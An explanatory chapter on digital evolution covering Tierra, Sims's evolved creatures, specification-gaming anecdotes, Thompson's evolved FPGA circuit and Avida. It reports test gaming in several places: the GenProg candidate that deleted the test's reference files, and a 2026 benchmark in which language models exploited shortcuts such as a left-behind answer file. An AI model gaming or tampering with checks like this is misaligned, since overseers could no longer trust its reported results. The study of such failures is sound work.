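The same program had also evolved a way to get extra processor time. In that run, Ray had made each program's time slice proportional to the memory it reserved. The program was 36 instructions long but reserved space for 72, so it received twice the time its code warranted. It then had to count down twice for each instruction it copied, so that it copied 36 instructions rather than 72. Ray called the result a mixed-up style that no human would use, "unless perhaps very intoxicated".

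### Complexity stops growing

Ray's definition of life requires both self-copying and open-ended evolution. In his early papers, he claimed that Tierra had both, and concluded that it was "rather easy to create life". A few years later, he conceded in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* that the programs had shown only modest increases in complexity. Around the turn of the millennium, he wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long and rich period Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis", which would mean that it does not meet his own definition of life.

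Complexity is harder to measure than length because a long program may be mostly junk. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured how much of a program is needed to determine its behaviour. Suppose 32²⁰ of the possible 80-instruction programs behave identically. That is as many as there would be if 20 positions could hold any of the 32 instructions, so the complexity is 80 − 20 = 60 instructions. In general, the complexity of a program of length *L* is *L* minus the base-32 logarithm of the number of programs of that length with the same behaviour.

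Nobody can check 32²⁰ programs, so Standish estimated the number by sampling mutants. He tested programs against one another in pairs to decide which behaved alike, which left 26 distinct types from a run of six billion instructions. A simpler measure, the number of positions where a mutation changes the behaviour, gave similar results with far less computing.

| Program | First appeared (millions of instructions) | Length | Positions that matter | Estimated complexity |
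|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0 | 80 | 62 | 70.0 |
| Short parasite | 2 | 45 | 34 | 36.8 |
| Longer type | 359 | 236 | 48 | 63.8 |
| Longest type listed | 3,321 | 397 | 28 | 34.3 |
| Last type to appear | 5,104 | 38 | 21 | 26.2 |

Programs in this run grew to as many as 526 instructions, but none of the 25 later types was more complex than the ancestor. The 397-instruction program had fewer than half as many positions that mattered as the ancestor did.

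Standish's result comes from a single run. He noted that the run was not especially long and that a different definition of behaviour would give different figures. Comparing programs in pairs could also miss some behaviour that needs three or more programs, although he thought social hyper-parasites would still leave a trace. Even so, his result agrees with what Ray concluded from watching many runs.

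*A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) explains that on a single computer, a program of twenty to sixty bytes that copies itself quickly will outcompete anything more elaborate, because extra code takes time to copy and fast copying is the only way to succeed. Copying errors may also limit how long programs can grow. Two of Ray's communities died out after their programs grew about ten times longer while the error rate stayed the same, probably because hardly any program could still produce an accurate copy.

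Other systems seem to have had similar trouble. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) compared two artificial systems with the fossil record. They measured how long the components of a system persist, and also measured versions of the systems without selection to see how much persistence comes from luck. Channon quotes Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard, who later suspected that no existing artificial system showed unbounded evolution. At that point only the fossil record had passed their test. Channon then reported that his own system had passed, took this as a reason to look for weaknesses in the test, and found two.

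### A nature reserve on the internet

Ray proposed to overcome the limit by giving the programs a more complicated world. In March 1995, by then at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, he asked volunteers to run a networked version of Tierra in the background on thousands of computers. He hoped this would produce a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of large animal appeared in a short time more than 500 million years ago.

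The programs could move between machines and would run on processor time that the owners weren't using. Since more of it is free at night, Ray imagined programs migrating around the planet to stay on its dark side. Copying quickly would no longer be enough, because a program that could find idle machines and avoid crowded ones would do better. He expected complexity to lead to more complexity as programs adapted to one another. He compared this to a rainforest on white sand, where most species have adapted to other living things rather than to the sand.

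Ray planned to let natural selection run freely and look through the results for anything useful, rather than breed programs for particular jobs. People know how to breed high-yield corn from poor wild corn, he argued, but nobody who had seen only algae could have imagined corn, and nobody knows how to breed algae into it. "Digital naturalists" would observe the reserve, capture promising programs, breed them and perhaps insert hand-written code. They would then "neuter" the programs to stop them reproducing, after which companies could sell them. He thought the most likely products were programs that find their way around networks, and he ruled out accounting software and anything else that has to be exact.

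He did not think buyers would need to understand the code. The owner of a guard dog can't inspect its brain, he wrote, but can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. Judging a program by its behaviour is reasonable when the tests resemble the situations in which it will work, but this standard is much weaker for rare situations. People who buy a puppy also know a lot about how dogs behave, and buyers of the first program from a new digital ecosystem would have no such experience.

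### Ray's argument for containment

Ray argued that none of this was dangerous because the programs could run only on Tierra's virtual computer. On a real machine they were data, no more able to act than the figures in a spreadsheet. The programs would have no direct access to the real network. The Tierra software, which did not evolve, would send their messages and move them between nodes, and only between participating machines. Ray also planned to limit how much each program could send. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project.

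Ray compared Tierra to email. He wrote that humans are uncontrollable and sometimes malicious, but their messages do no harm on the network because they are only data. Email viruses later undermined this comparison by showing that data is harmless only as long as nothing executes it. Melissa in 1999 and ILOVEYOU in 2000 spread because recipients opened attachments that their computers then ran as programs.

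Ray's argument was still a good one for programs inside the reserve, if the Tierra software had no serious faults. But his plan for harvesting programs weakened the argument. He suggested translating domesticated programs into code that ran directly on customers' machines, so that they would run faster. Neutering them and banning mutation would stop them from spreading and evolving, but the virtual computer would no longer limit what they could do.

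### What the network produced

Ray's group built a much smaller network than he had proposed. *Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) describes about 150 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. Tierra slept for ten minutes whenever someone touched a machine's keyboard or mouse. To prevent small, fast copiers from taking over one machine, Ray added an "apocalypse" that killed everything on a machine at random intervals, so only lines that moved between machines could survive.

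Ray also started with a more complex ancestor. It had ten "cells", which in this system are processes running the same program in parallel. Cells are of different types if they run different parts of the code. Two of the ancestor's cells copied the program, and the other eight gathered information about other machines to choose a destination. Ray wanted to know whether both types would survive and whether evolution would add a third.

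At first the sensing cells disappeared. Ray (1998), in *Non-functional Sensory System*, describes a typical descendant that had as many as 256 copying cells and no sensing cells, used only 2.9 per cent of its code and moved between machines at random. According to Blakeslee, in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, the project programmer Joseph Hart then found bugs in the sensing code. The cells had been supplying useless information, so programs lost nothing by dropping them. Their disappearance was therefore weak evidence that evolution favours simplicity even in a complicated world.

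Ray (1998) reports in *Functional Sensory System* that both cell types persisted once the bugs were fixed. Some genes (sections of code with a particular job) were also duplicated, and the two copies slowly diverged, one in the copying cells and the other in the sensing cells. Biologists regard this process of duplication and divergence as an important way for complex organisms to evolve. Later, the sensing cells split into two groups with different tasks, making three cell types in total.

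These results are interesting but a long way from a Cambrian explosion. The programs started with two cell types, and Ray's group had to work hard to establish that there were now three, because evolved code running in several parallel processes is very hard to read. Standish summarized the work as a "mixed success", without the growth in complexity that Ray had aimed for. Ray did not claim to have shown a route to artificial intelligence. He wrote that evolution had produced the human mind in organic chemistry, but might be like an artist who can paint in oils but can't carve stone. No digital organism had yet contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, and he saw no evidence either way on whether evolution could also produce a mind in computers.

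### Copiers from random code

Ray always supplied the first self-copying program, so Tierra could not show how such a program might arise. Andrew Pargellis later got self-copying programs to emerge from random code in a system derived from Tierra. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues studied the same question in several programming languages.

In their main experiment, they filled a memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and then split it back into two strings. Nothing scored the strings, and nearly all of them did nothing useful at first. But often a string eventually appeared that overwrote its partner with a copy of itself. The copies then did the same to their partners and soon spread through the memory. This could happen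 even without random mutation, because the strings kept altering one another.

The team also saw self-copying programs arise in simulations that used the instruction set of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. This suggests that Ray was too pessimistic about ordinary machine code, at least about whether self-copying could start there. The choice of language still matters. In one very simple language, a self-copying program is possible, but none arose in the team's experiments.

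Ray had to write the first self-copying program by hand, but such programs can arise without a designer under suitable conditions. The team also reported that interactions between programs kept becoming more complex after the first copiers appeared. But Tierra was also active in its early stages, and programs that begin by chance may level off as Ray's did.

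## Karl Sims's virtual creatures and the trouble with fitness scores

Unlike Ray, Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, wrote several fitness functions. In two 1994 papers, he described simulated animals that had evolved to swim, walk, jump, follow a light or compete for a cube. Other researchers had evolved controllers for two-dimensional stick figures with hand-drawn bodies. Sims evolved the body and the nervous system together, in three dimensions, so that each could adapt to the other.

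### From a graph to a body

Each creature's genotype is a directed graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node describes a rigid rectangular block by giving its dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it to its parent block, and how far that joint can turn. Each arrow gives the position, angle and scale at which the next block attaches, and whether that block is mirrored.

To grow a creature, the program makes a block for the first node, then follows the arrows and makes another block for each node it reaches. An arrow can lead back to its own node, and the program then repeats the block up to a limit stored in that node. Suppose a "body" node has an arrow to itself and a limit of three, plus two arrows to a "leg" node, one of them mirrored. The program makes three body segments in a row, each with a left and a right leg. Two nodes and three arrows thus produce nine blocks, and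 a single mutation in the leg node can lengthen all six legs.

Each node also contains a smaller graph, which describes part of the nervous system. Its sensors measure joint angles, contact with a surface and the direction of a light. Each neuron applies one of 23 functions to at most three inputs. Some neurons add or compare signals, while others oscillate and can supply a rhythm without any input. Effectors turn the resulting signals into forces at the joints. The maximum force is greater for thicker blocks, as it is for thicker muscles.

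When the program repeats a block, it repeats the block's circuit too, so each of the six legs in the example has its own controller. A circuit can exchange signals with neighbouring blocks and with a central group of neurons that is not repeated. One evolved swimmer paddled with four similar flippers, each controlled by its own copy of the same circuit. Brooks had designed a similar arrangement of separate leg reflexes for Genghis by hand.

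### Testing and breeding

A run started with random graphs. The program discarded creatures with too many blocks, or with blocks that stayed stuck inside one another, and tested the rest for about ten seconds of simulated time. At each step the neurons read the sensors and set the forces at the joints, and the physics simulation calculated how the body moved. On land there was gravity and a floor with friction. For water, Sims switched gravity off and applied resistance to every moving surface. Ray, who later evolved similar creatures, reports in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* that Sims found the physics the hardest part to write, and that it took more than 95 per cent of the processor time.

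Sims used a different score for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|
| Swimming | Distance from the starting point per unit of time, with extra weight on the end of the test |
| Walking | Horizontal speed |
| Jumping | Greatest height of the creature's lowest part |
| Following | Average speed towards a light, over several trials with the light in different places |

The swimming score rules out some easy ways of doing well. It measures distance from the start, so swimming in circles gains little credit. It also gives extra weight to speed near the end of the test, which favours creatures that keep moving over those that push off once and glide.

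The population was typically 300 creatures. The best fifth survived, and these 60 produced 240 offspring, with the highest scorers producing the most. About 40 per cent of the offspring had one parent, 30 per cent came from recombining the nodes of two parents, and 30 per cent came from grafting part of one parent's graph onto the other's. Mutations then changed some of the numbers, moved or removed arrows, and added new nodes, so a genotype could become more complicated over time.

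Each run lasted 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 different creatures and took around three hours on a 32-processor Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel supercomputer.

The swimmers included simple paddlers, tail-waggers and long water snakes. On land, some creatures shuffled, some moved like inchworms, and some rocked themselves forward by waving a limb in the air. A few walked on something like legs. Some light-followers steered reliably, while others failed to turn when the light was at certain angles. Within a run, the population tended to converge on one design, but separate runs produced very different ones. Sims says in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* that the animals in his well-known video came from many independent simulations, so viewers see the best of many attempts.

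Other groups reproduced the basic result. Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures*, list several such projects, including their own swimmers and crawlers. In another, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack built real robots from virtual crawlers.

Sims wrote that a creature's evolved control system can be difficult to analyse and may contain parts that do nothing. He thought a main benefit of his method was that nobody had to understand how the system worked. In *The Power of Simulation*, Hayles quotes his suggestion that evolving intelligent creatures might be easier than designing them. His results support this for swimming and crawling, where a short formula can measure success, but they provide little evidence about abilities for which nobody knows how to write such a formula.

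### Opponents that evolve

Sims's second paper replaced the fixed score with a contest. Two creatures start on opposite sides of a cube and have eight seconds to get control of it. If their final distances from the cube are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first creature's score is

*f*₁ = 1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

and the second creature's score is the same with the distances swapped. A creature that ends 1 unit away while its opponent is 3 units away gets 1 + 2/4 = 1.5, and the opponent gets 0.5. A creature therefore gains by approaching the cube or by keeping its rival away from it. If both are touching the cube, an adjustment favours the one that surrounds it more.

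This is *coevolution*, in which a creature's success depends on others that are also evolving. Ray's parasites and hosts had coevolved too, without a fitness score. Because an opponent can improve, a strategy that wins in one generation may lose a few generations later. Sims hoped this would lead to more complex behaviour than a fixed target would.

Sims had to decide which creatures would compete against each other. Testing every pair in a population of 300 would take 44,850 contests per generation. Random pairs would need only 150, but then a creature's score might depend mostly on whether it drew a weak opponent. He found the results most interesting when he matched every creature against the best one from the previous generation, which takes about 300 contests. In most of these runs he kept two separate species, and the creatures in each competed only against the other species' best from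 the previous generation.

Some creatures evolved to push their opponents away, and others to cover the cube or knock it aside and follow it. In some runs, the lead changed many times. In another, one species did well early and the other never evolved an effective response.

Such scores make it hard to tell whether the creatures are improving. The two scores in a contest always add up to 2, so the average stays at 1 even if both species become much better. Sims had no overall measure of success and compared the runs by eye. He also pitted the best creatures from different runs against each other. The overall winner swept the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. It narrowly beat a creature that was just a single arm and used its light sensors to follow the cube.

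That arm was unusual, since most of the creatures behaved the same way whatever their opponent did. One crab-like animal walked well but kept going past the cube and over its rival. Sims thought it might be easier for a lineage to adapt over generations than to evolve an individual that could adapt during a contest. With only one or two species, a creature met few strategies and had little need to be flexible. He suggested using many species, which would have been a better test of whether competition leads to anything like intelligence.

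### Why the tall creatures won

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers including Sims, describes his first attempt to evolve walking. He scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, they became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

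A fitness score based on average speed can rank a creature that falls over above one that walks. Suppose one creature is a rigid pole two metres tall. When it topples, its centre of mass moves about one metre sideways, which over ten seconds is an average of 0.1 metres per second. If the best early walker shuffles along at 0.05 metres per second, the pole scores twice as much without a working nervous system.

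The pole is also easier to improve. A mutation that makes it ten per cent taller changes one number and raises its score by ten per cent. The shuffler may need a better limb, a steady rhythm and the right timing between them before it goes noticeably faster, so a mutation that supplies only one may not help. Only the best 60 creatures reproduce, so the shuffler has no offspring once 60 others fall fast enough to beat it. Selection acts only on current scores, so the shuffler is eliminated even though its descendants might have walked much faster than any pole can fall.

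Sims fixed the scoring by letting each creature settle before the test began. The program switched off friction and muscle forces, ran the physics until the centre of mass stopped sinking, and then started measuring. In the example, the pole is already on the floor when measuring starts, so it scores zero. The shuffler comes first at 0.05, and its slightly faster offspring have an advantage.

Hayles places the tall creatures in the cube contest, where they fell onto the cube before their opponents could reach it. Both accounts are probably right, since Sims's papers describe precautions against falling in both the walking tests and the contests. In the contests, he let the creatures settle first and made taller ones start further back. Hayles argues that a designer's intentions are only implicit in the score and become explicit when the designer changes the rules. Sims had always wanted walking,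 but until he saw the tall creatures he had no particular reason to specify that falling didn't count.

Rewriting the score would not have solved every problem, because the simulated physics had faults too. Lehman and colleagues describe swimmers that twitched small body parts so quickly that calculation errors added up and propelled them at impossible speeds. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, triggering a fault that threw them into the air. Swimming speed and jumping height were reasonable measures, but Sims had to correct the physics before they were much use.

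### Ninety stories

Lehman and colleagues collected such stories by sending a call to mailing lists for researchers who work with evolution in computers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Everyone whose submission was chosen became a co-author. The organizers then sorted the anecdotes into four categories.

| Category | What happened | Example |
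|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | The score differed from what the researcher wanted | Sims's tall creatures |
| Unintended debugging | A high score came from an unknown fault in software or hardware | A brake for landing aircraft produced a force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, which scored as a perfectly gentle stop. |
| Exceeded expectations | The solution was valid, but the researcher had not thought of it or had thought it impossible | A simulated six-legged robot walked without its feet touching the ground, by turning over and using its elbows |
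| Convergence with biology | The result resembled something in nature | Parasites in Tierra |

The first category also includes programs in a system called Avida that stopped copying themselves under test conditions. The third includes Adrian Thompson's evolved electronic circuit, whose workings were very hard to explain.

In another anecdote, fixing the score created a new problem. Peter Krcah was evolving creatures to jump and at first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. One creature evolved a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air, scoring nearly ten times as high without jumping. The scores alone suggested a great success, and Krcah found the problem only by watching the creatures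 move.

Another case comes from GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, a candidate repair scored well if its output was close to the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared because one candidate had deleted the files. With nothing to compare against, the scoring program gave full marks to that candidate and all the others, though they were still clearly broken. Unlike the tall creatures, this candidate did well by damaging the test itself, which it could do because it had access to the files the test depended on.

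Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in evolution on computers. Their collection shows that it happens in many kinds of system, including simulated animals, lens design, video games and physical robots, and that the problem is not limited to one research group or one badly written simulator. A list of known failures helps researchers see what to guard against, even if nobody knows how frequent each one is.

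But the collection can't show how often surprises occur, because nobody knows how many experiments the 90 stories came from. Surprises would be routine if there were 300 experiments, but rare or rarely reported if there were 300,000. The organizers also chose only 32 of the 90 stories for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, so the published ones are probably funnier and stranger than the average surprise.

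Other biases would make surprises look rarer than they are. Researchers usually fix a faulty score and publish only the final experiment, and many such stories must have disappeared when people left the field. Exploits that nobody noticed also go unreported, and Krcah would have missed the false jumps if he had looked only at the scores. Lehman and colleagues recognized the limitation and suggested surveying researchers about how often they experience surprise. It would be better still to choose a set of experiments in advance, ask the researchers to write down what they expect, and then inspect every high-scoring result.

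Researchers who work on language models have begun to count similar failures, which they call *reward hacking*. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models computer tasks that offered shortcuts, such as a file of answers left where the model could find it. The models exploited the shortcuts at rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent, and simple changes to the test environment reduced exploits by 87.7 per cent. Most of the comparison uses only 40 tasks per model, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, warns that such rates depend on the particular tasks and setup. Sims's creatures evolved under the same score that they exploited, whereas the models Thaman tested had finished training before they met these tasks, so any tendency to take shortcuts was already present.

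## Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit: it worked but was hard to explain

Sims had to repair his simulated physics because his creatures exploited its faults. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a real chip instead of a simulation. In 1996 he evolved circuits on the chip and scored each one on its measured output, so a circuit could use any physical effect in the silicon that improved its score. The final circuit, which Thompson describes in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, did its job almost perfectly, but he could not fully explain how it worked.

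The chip was a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), which a user can turn into different circuits by loading different bits into its memory. It had 4,096 cells in a square grid, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could perform any logical operation on two inputs, such as AND or OR, and exchanged signals with its four neighbours. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. No setting could damage the chip, so Thompson could load any string, including ones no engineer would try.

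### Two tones and no clock

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no components outside the chip and no clock, which would have made the task easy by letting the circuit count ticks during each wave. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond. The high half of each cycle lasts much longer, 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz, and many people thought the task was impossible.

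Thompson started with 50 random strings. In each generation the best one survived unchanged, and the other 49 places went to offspring, with more offspring for higher-ranked parents. The program often combined two parents, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring. To test a circuit, it played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. For each burst, an integrator added up the output voltage over time and gave a single reading. The score was

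*F* = 1/10 × | *k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

where *k*₁ = 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ = 1/30,527.973. A circuit scores well if its average output is very different for the two tones. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so either tone may produce the high output.

Small details of the score mattered. The two constants differ by less than one per cent, and Thompson chose them so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. When he set both to 1, slight differences in how the integrator measured the two tones gave such circuits a small advantage, and evolution got stuck on them. He had also tried checking only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a 0, but that failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

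An oscilloscope on the output showed how the best circuit changed.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Always 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Mostly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady for 1 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
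| 3,500 | Correct, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000 but saw no further change. Each test took about five seconds, so the whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

### Thirty-two cells

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. This ruled out about half of the cells. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the circuit got worse, the program released the cell. By repeating this, and watching the oscilloscope for effects too small for the score to detect, he found that the circuit needed only 32 cells. (Popular accounts often say 37.)

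Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. Fixing the value of one of these cells, in the top left corner, had a small effect, such as a few stray pulses or a slight delay before the output changed. Fixing the value of another, at the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit's performance. Two working signals passed through that cell, but its own output went nowhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

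The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's case was at 31 °C, give or take five degrees. At that temperature the output was steadily high for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and steadily low below 1.6 kHz, so both test tones were well away from the frequencies at which it switched. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the switching frequencies, and in each case one of the two tones began to produce occasional wrong pulses.

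Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit scored about 7 per cent lower there, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same type. Its performance therefore depended on the particular piece of silicon, but the results Thompson reported for these tests don't support the common claim that it stopped working anywhere else.

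### Why evolution used effects that designers suppress

A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors. It amplifies so strongly that its output normally goes to its highest or lowest voltage, and engineers treat those two states as 1 and 0. This simplification works only if the gate has time to settle before its inputs change. Designers therefore restrict feedback loops, usually by letting signals go round them only when a clock ticks. They also break a circuit into parts and limit how the parts can affect one another. Thompson argued that without such restrictions, a designer would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once.

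These rules exist to make circuits easier for people to design. Thompson's algorithm did not enforce them, because it scored circuits only on their output. If a mutation raised the score, it spread, even if it worked through a feedback loop or a slight, accidental electrical interaction between neighbouring cells.

*Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) generalises this into the hypothesis that conventional methods search only limited regions of the possible circuits, and that evolution can explore some of the rest. Thompson thought his circuit probably used much less silicon than a human design would need, though he admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong. He did not test his circuit against a human design, so the saving is plausible but unproven.

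Evolution was especially likely to use unusual physical effects because the circuit had no clock. To measure time, the circuit had to rely on properties of its own components, many of which change with temperature. A hand-made circuit without a clock would probably have been sensitive to temperature too. The experiment therefore shows how freely evolution can use physical effects, but not how often it would use them in a task that allowed a more conventional solution.

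### What Thompson and Layzell explained

Thompson returned to the circuit with his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*. They temporarily treated the cells as ordinary logic gates, drew the circuit diagram, and divided it into three parts. This worked surprisingly well. When the input goes high, a series of gates breaks every feedback loop in the first two parts. (An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever its other input, so a signal can't travel round a loop that includes it.) Within 20 nanoseconds, those gates settle at fixed values and stay there until the input falls. The third part, which holds the output, doesn't change either.

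When the input falls, the loops start up again. Within 200 nanoseconds, the output takes the right value for the length of the pulse that just ended. This was hard to believe, because the circuit had seemed completely inactive during the pulse and so should have had no record of its length. Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They monitored at least one signal from each loop and saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to observe from outside, and it found none.

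They then went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. They saw similar oscillations inside the first part of the final circuit. From these findings they pieced together most of the mechanism:

1. Something about the first part changes slowly during a pulse.
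2. When the pulse ends, this determines how the first part begins to oscillate.
3. The other two parts turn the difference, which appears within the first 100 nanoseconds, into a steady high or low output.

Thompson and Layzell reproduced the third step in a simulation. This step depends on precise delays in the signals that leave the first part, and those delays also explained why the unconnected cells mattered. The cells all lay on or beside the path of those signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

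The first step remained unexplained, because they understood how the circuit used its timer but couldn't identify the timer itself. A simulation of the whole circuit never worked, even when they varied the delays and stray electrical effects. A copy built from separate small chips also failed. They ruled out several causes, including heat from the circuit itself, and guessed that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

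Even this partial explanation had a practical use. A circuit that passes tests lasting a few seconds might still go wrong after hours of normal operation, and evolution could not select against that. Thompson and Layzell concluded that such long-term misbehaviour was very unlikely, because every high half-cycle returns all the logic to the same state. But the argument doesn't cover ageing or temperature, which could alter the unexplained effect.

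Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Layzell and Jon Bird also had difficulty understanding how their evolved oscillators worked, even those that stayed within the rules.

### Does evolved hardware have to be fragile?

Other experiments showed the same sensitivity. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits that evolved to switch on and off at chosen frequencies, but their actual frequencies varied with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another.

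Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, repeated this kind of experiment on a newer type of chip. They first loaded a simple hand-made oscillator onto four supposedly identical chips, and it ran at four different frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz. Then they evolved an oscillator on one chip and moved it to three others. It produced no output on two of them and a very different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C greatly raised the frequency until the output stopped, but it recovered once the chip cooled. The evolved oscillator was not very steady even before these tests, so this was a severe case.

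But all these circuits evolved under narrow conditions. Thompson pointed out that his worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it evolved, and that selection had not favoured circuits that worked outside that range. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on its performance across all of them. A circuit that is perfect on one chip but useless on the other nine would then average 10 per cent and lose to one that gets 60 per cent on all ten, although it would win if only the first chip were tested. The chips can run at the same time, so the extra tests need not slow evolution down.

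Thompson built equipment for this, called the "Evolvatron", and described the approach in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). He and Layzell continued the work in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). An earlier circuit of his had shown that evolved hardware can tolerate faults. It controlled a real robot with only 32 bits of memory and a few other components, and kept working if any one of those bits became stuck at 0 or 1.

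In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, addressed the problem of moving an evolved circuit. They evolved robot controllers built from individual transistors and, in some experiments, required them to work in several areas of one chip. They deliberately used a poor camera so that the circuits had to cope with noisy images. The controllers evolved on a real chip with a simulated robot, then worked on a physical robot.

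So evolved hardware can be robust, but only if researchers include the right variation in the tests. They can't test every combination of chip, temperature and voltage, and a circuit may still depend on something they didn't think to vary. Robust circuits may also be somewhat less efficient, since a circuit that has to work on every chip can't use the peculiarities of one.

Fragility held the field back, and so did a lack of documented chips. Thompson's chip was unusual because its manufacturer, Xilinx, published what every configuration bit did. Xilinx then discontinued the chip, and manufacturers began to keep this information secret. Whitley and colleagues argue that these changes stopped most work of Thompson's kind for nearly two decades, until other engineers worked out the configuration format of a newer chip. They note that the halt had earlier been blamed more on slow tests and the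 difficulty of evolving larger circuits.

### Wireless chips and neural networks

Machine-designed hardware attracted attention again when Karahan and colleagues (2024) published *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*. Wireless chips contain metal structures that guide and combine high-frequency signals. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. Karahan's team instead divided the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. A neural network learned to predict how any pattern would behave, and a search program used those predictions to find patterns that met a specification. The team produced designs in minutes, had some made, and measured their performance.

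The paper shows that this method can quickly find useful shapes that engineers would be unlikely to draw, but it does not test whether engineers can understand them. Press coverage spread the idea that they can't, quoting one of the researchers, Kaushik Sengupta, as saying that humans could not really understand the structures. He was right in the sense that nobody can look at such a pattern and give a short reason for each square. But engineers can use standard electromagnetic theory to predict what the whole pattern will do, and they can check a design in a simulator before making it. Thompson and Layzell understood their circuit less well than this, because they never had a simulation that reproduced it.

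Researchers who study trained neural networks use methods much like Thompson and Layzell's. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) approximated parts of a language model with easier-to-interpret components and traced which of them contributed to an answer. They then suppressed or strengthened those components to see whether the answer changed as expected, much as Thompson had fixed the outputs of cells. When the model added 36 and 59, for instance, one set of components estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. The researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their approximation left some of the model's computation unexplained. They did have an advantage over Thompson and Layzell, because a neural network has no unknown capacitance. Researchers with access to the model can read every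 number in it and repeat every calculation, but they lack a way to describe what so many numbers do together.

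## Avida: evolution with a complete record

Thompson and Layzell worked out most of their circuit's mechanism after going back to one of its ancestors. Avida, a software platform for evolving self-copying programs, can save every ancestor of the programs alive at the end of a run. A researcher can then run any of these ancestors again, or change it and see what happens.

### Separate memory and extra processor time

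In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke trace the platform to 1992, when the physicist Chris Adami tried to get Tierra's programs to do arithmetic. He monitored each program's inputs and outputs. If an output was the sum of two inputs, he gave the program extra processor time, which helped it copy itself sooner. Some simple abilities evolved, but Tierra was too limited for the experiments he had in mind. In 1993 Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began to write Avida.

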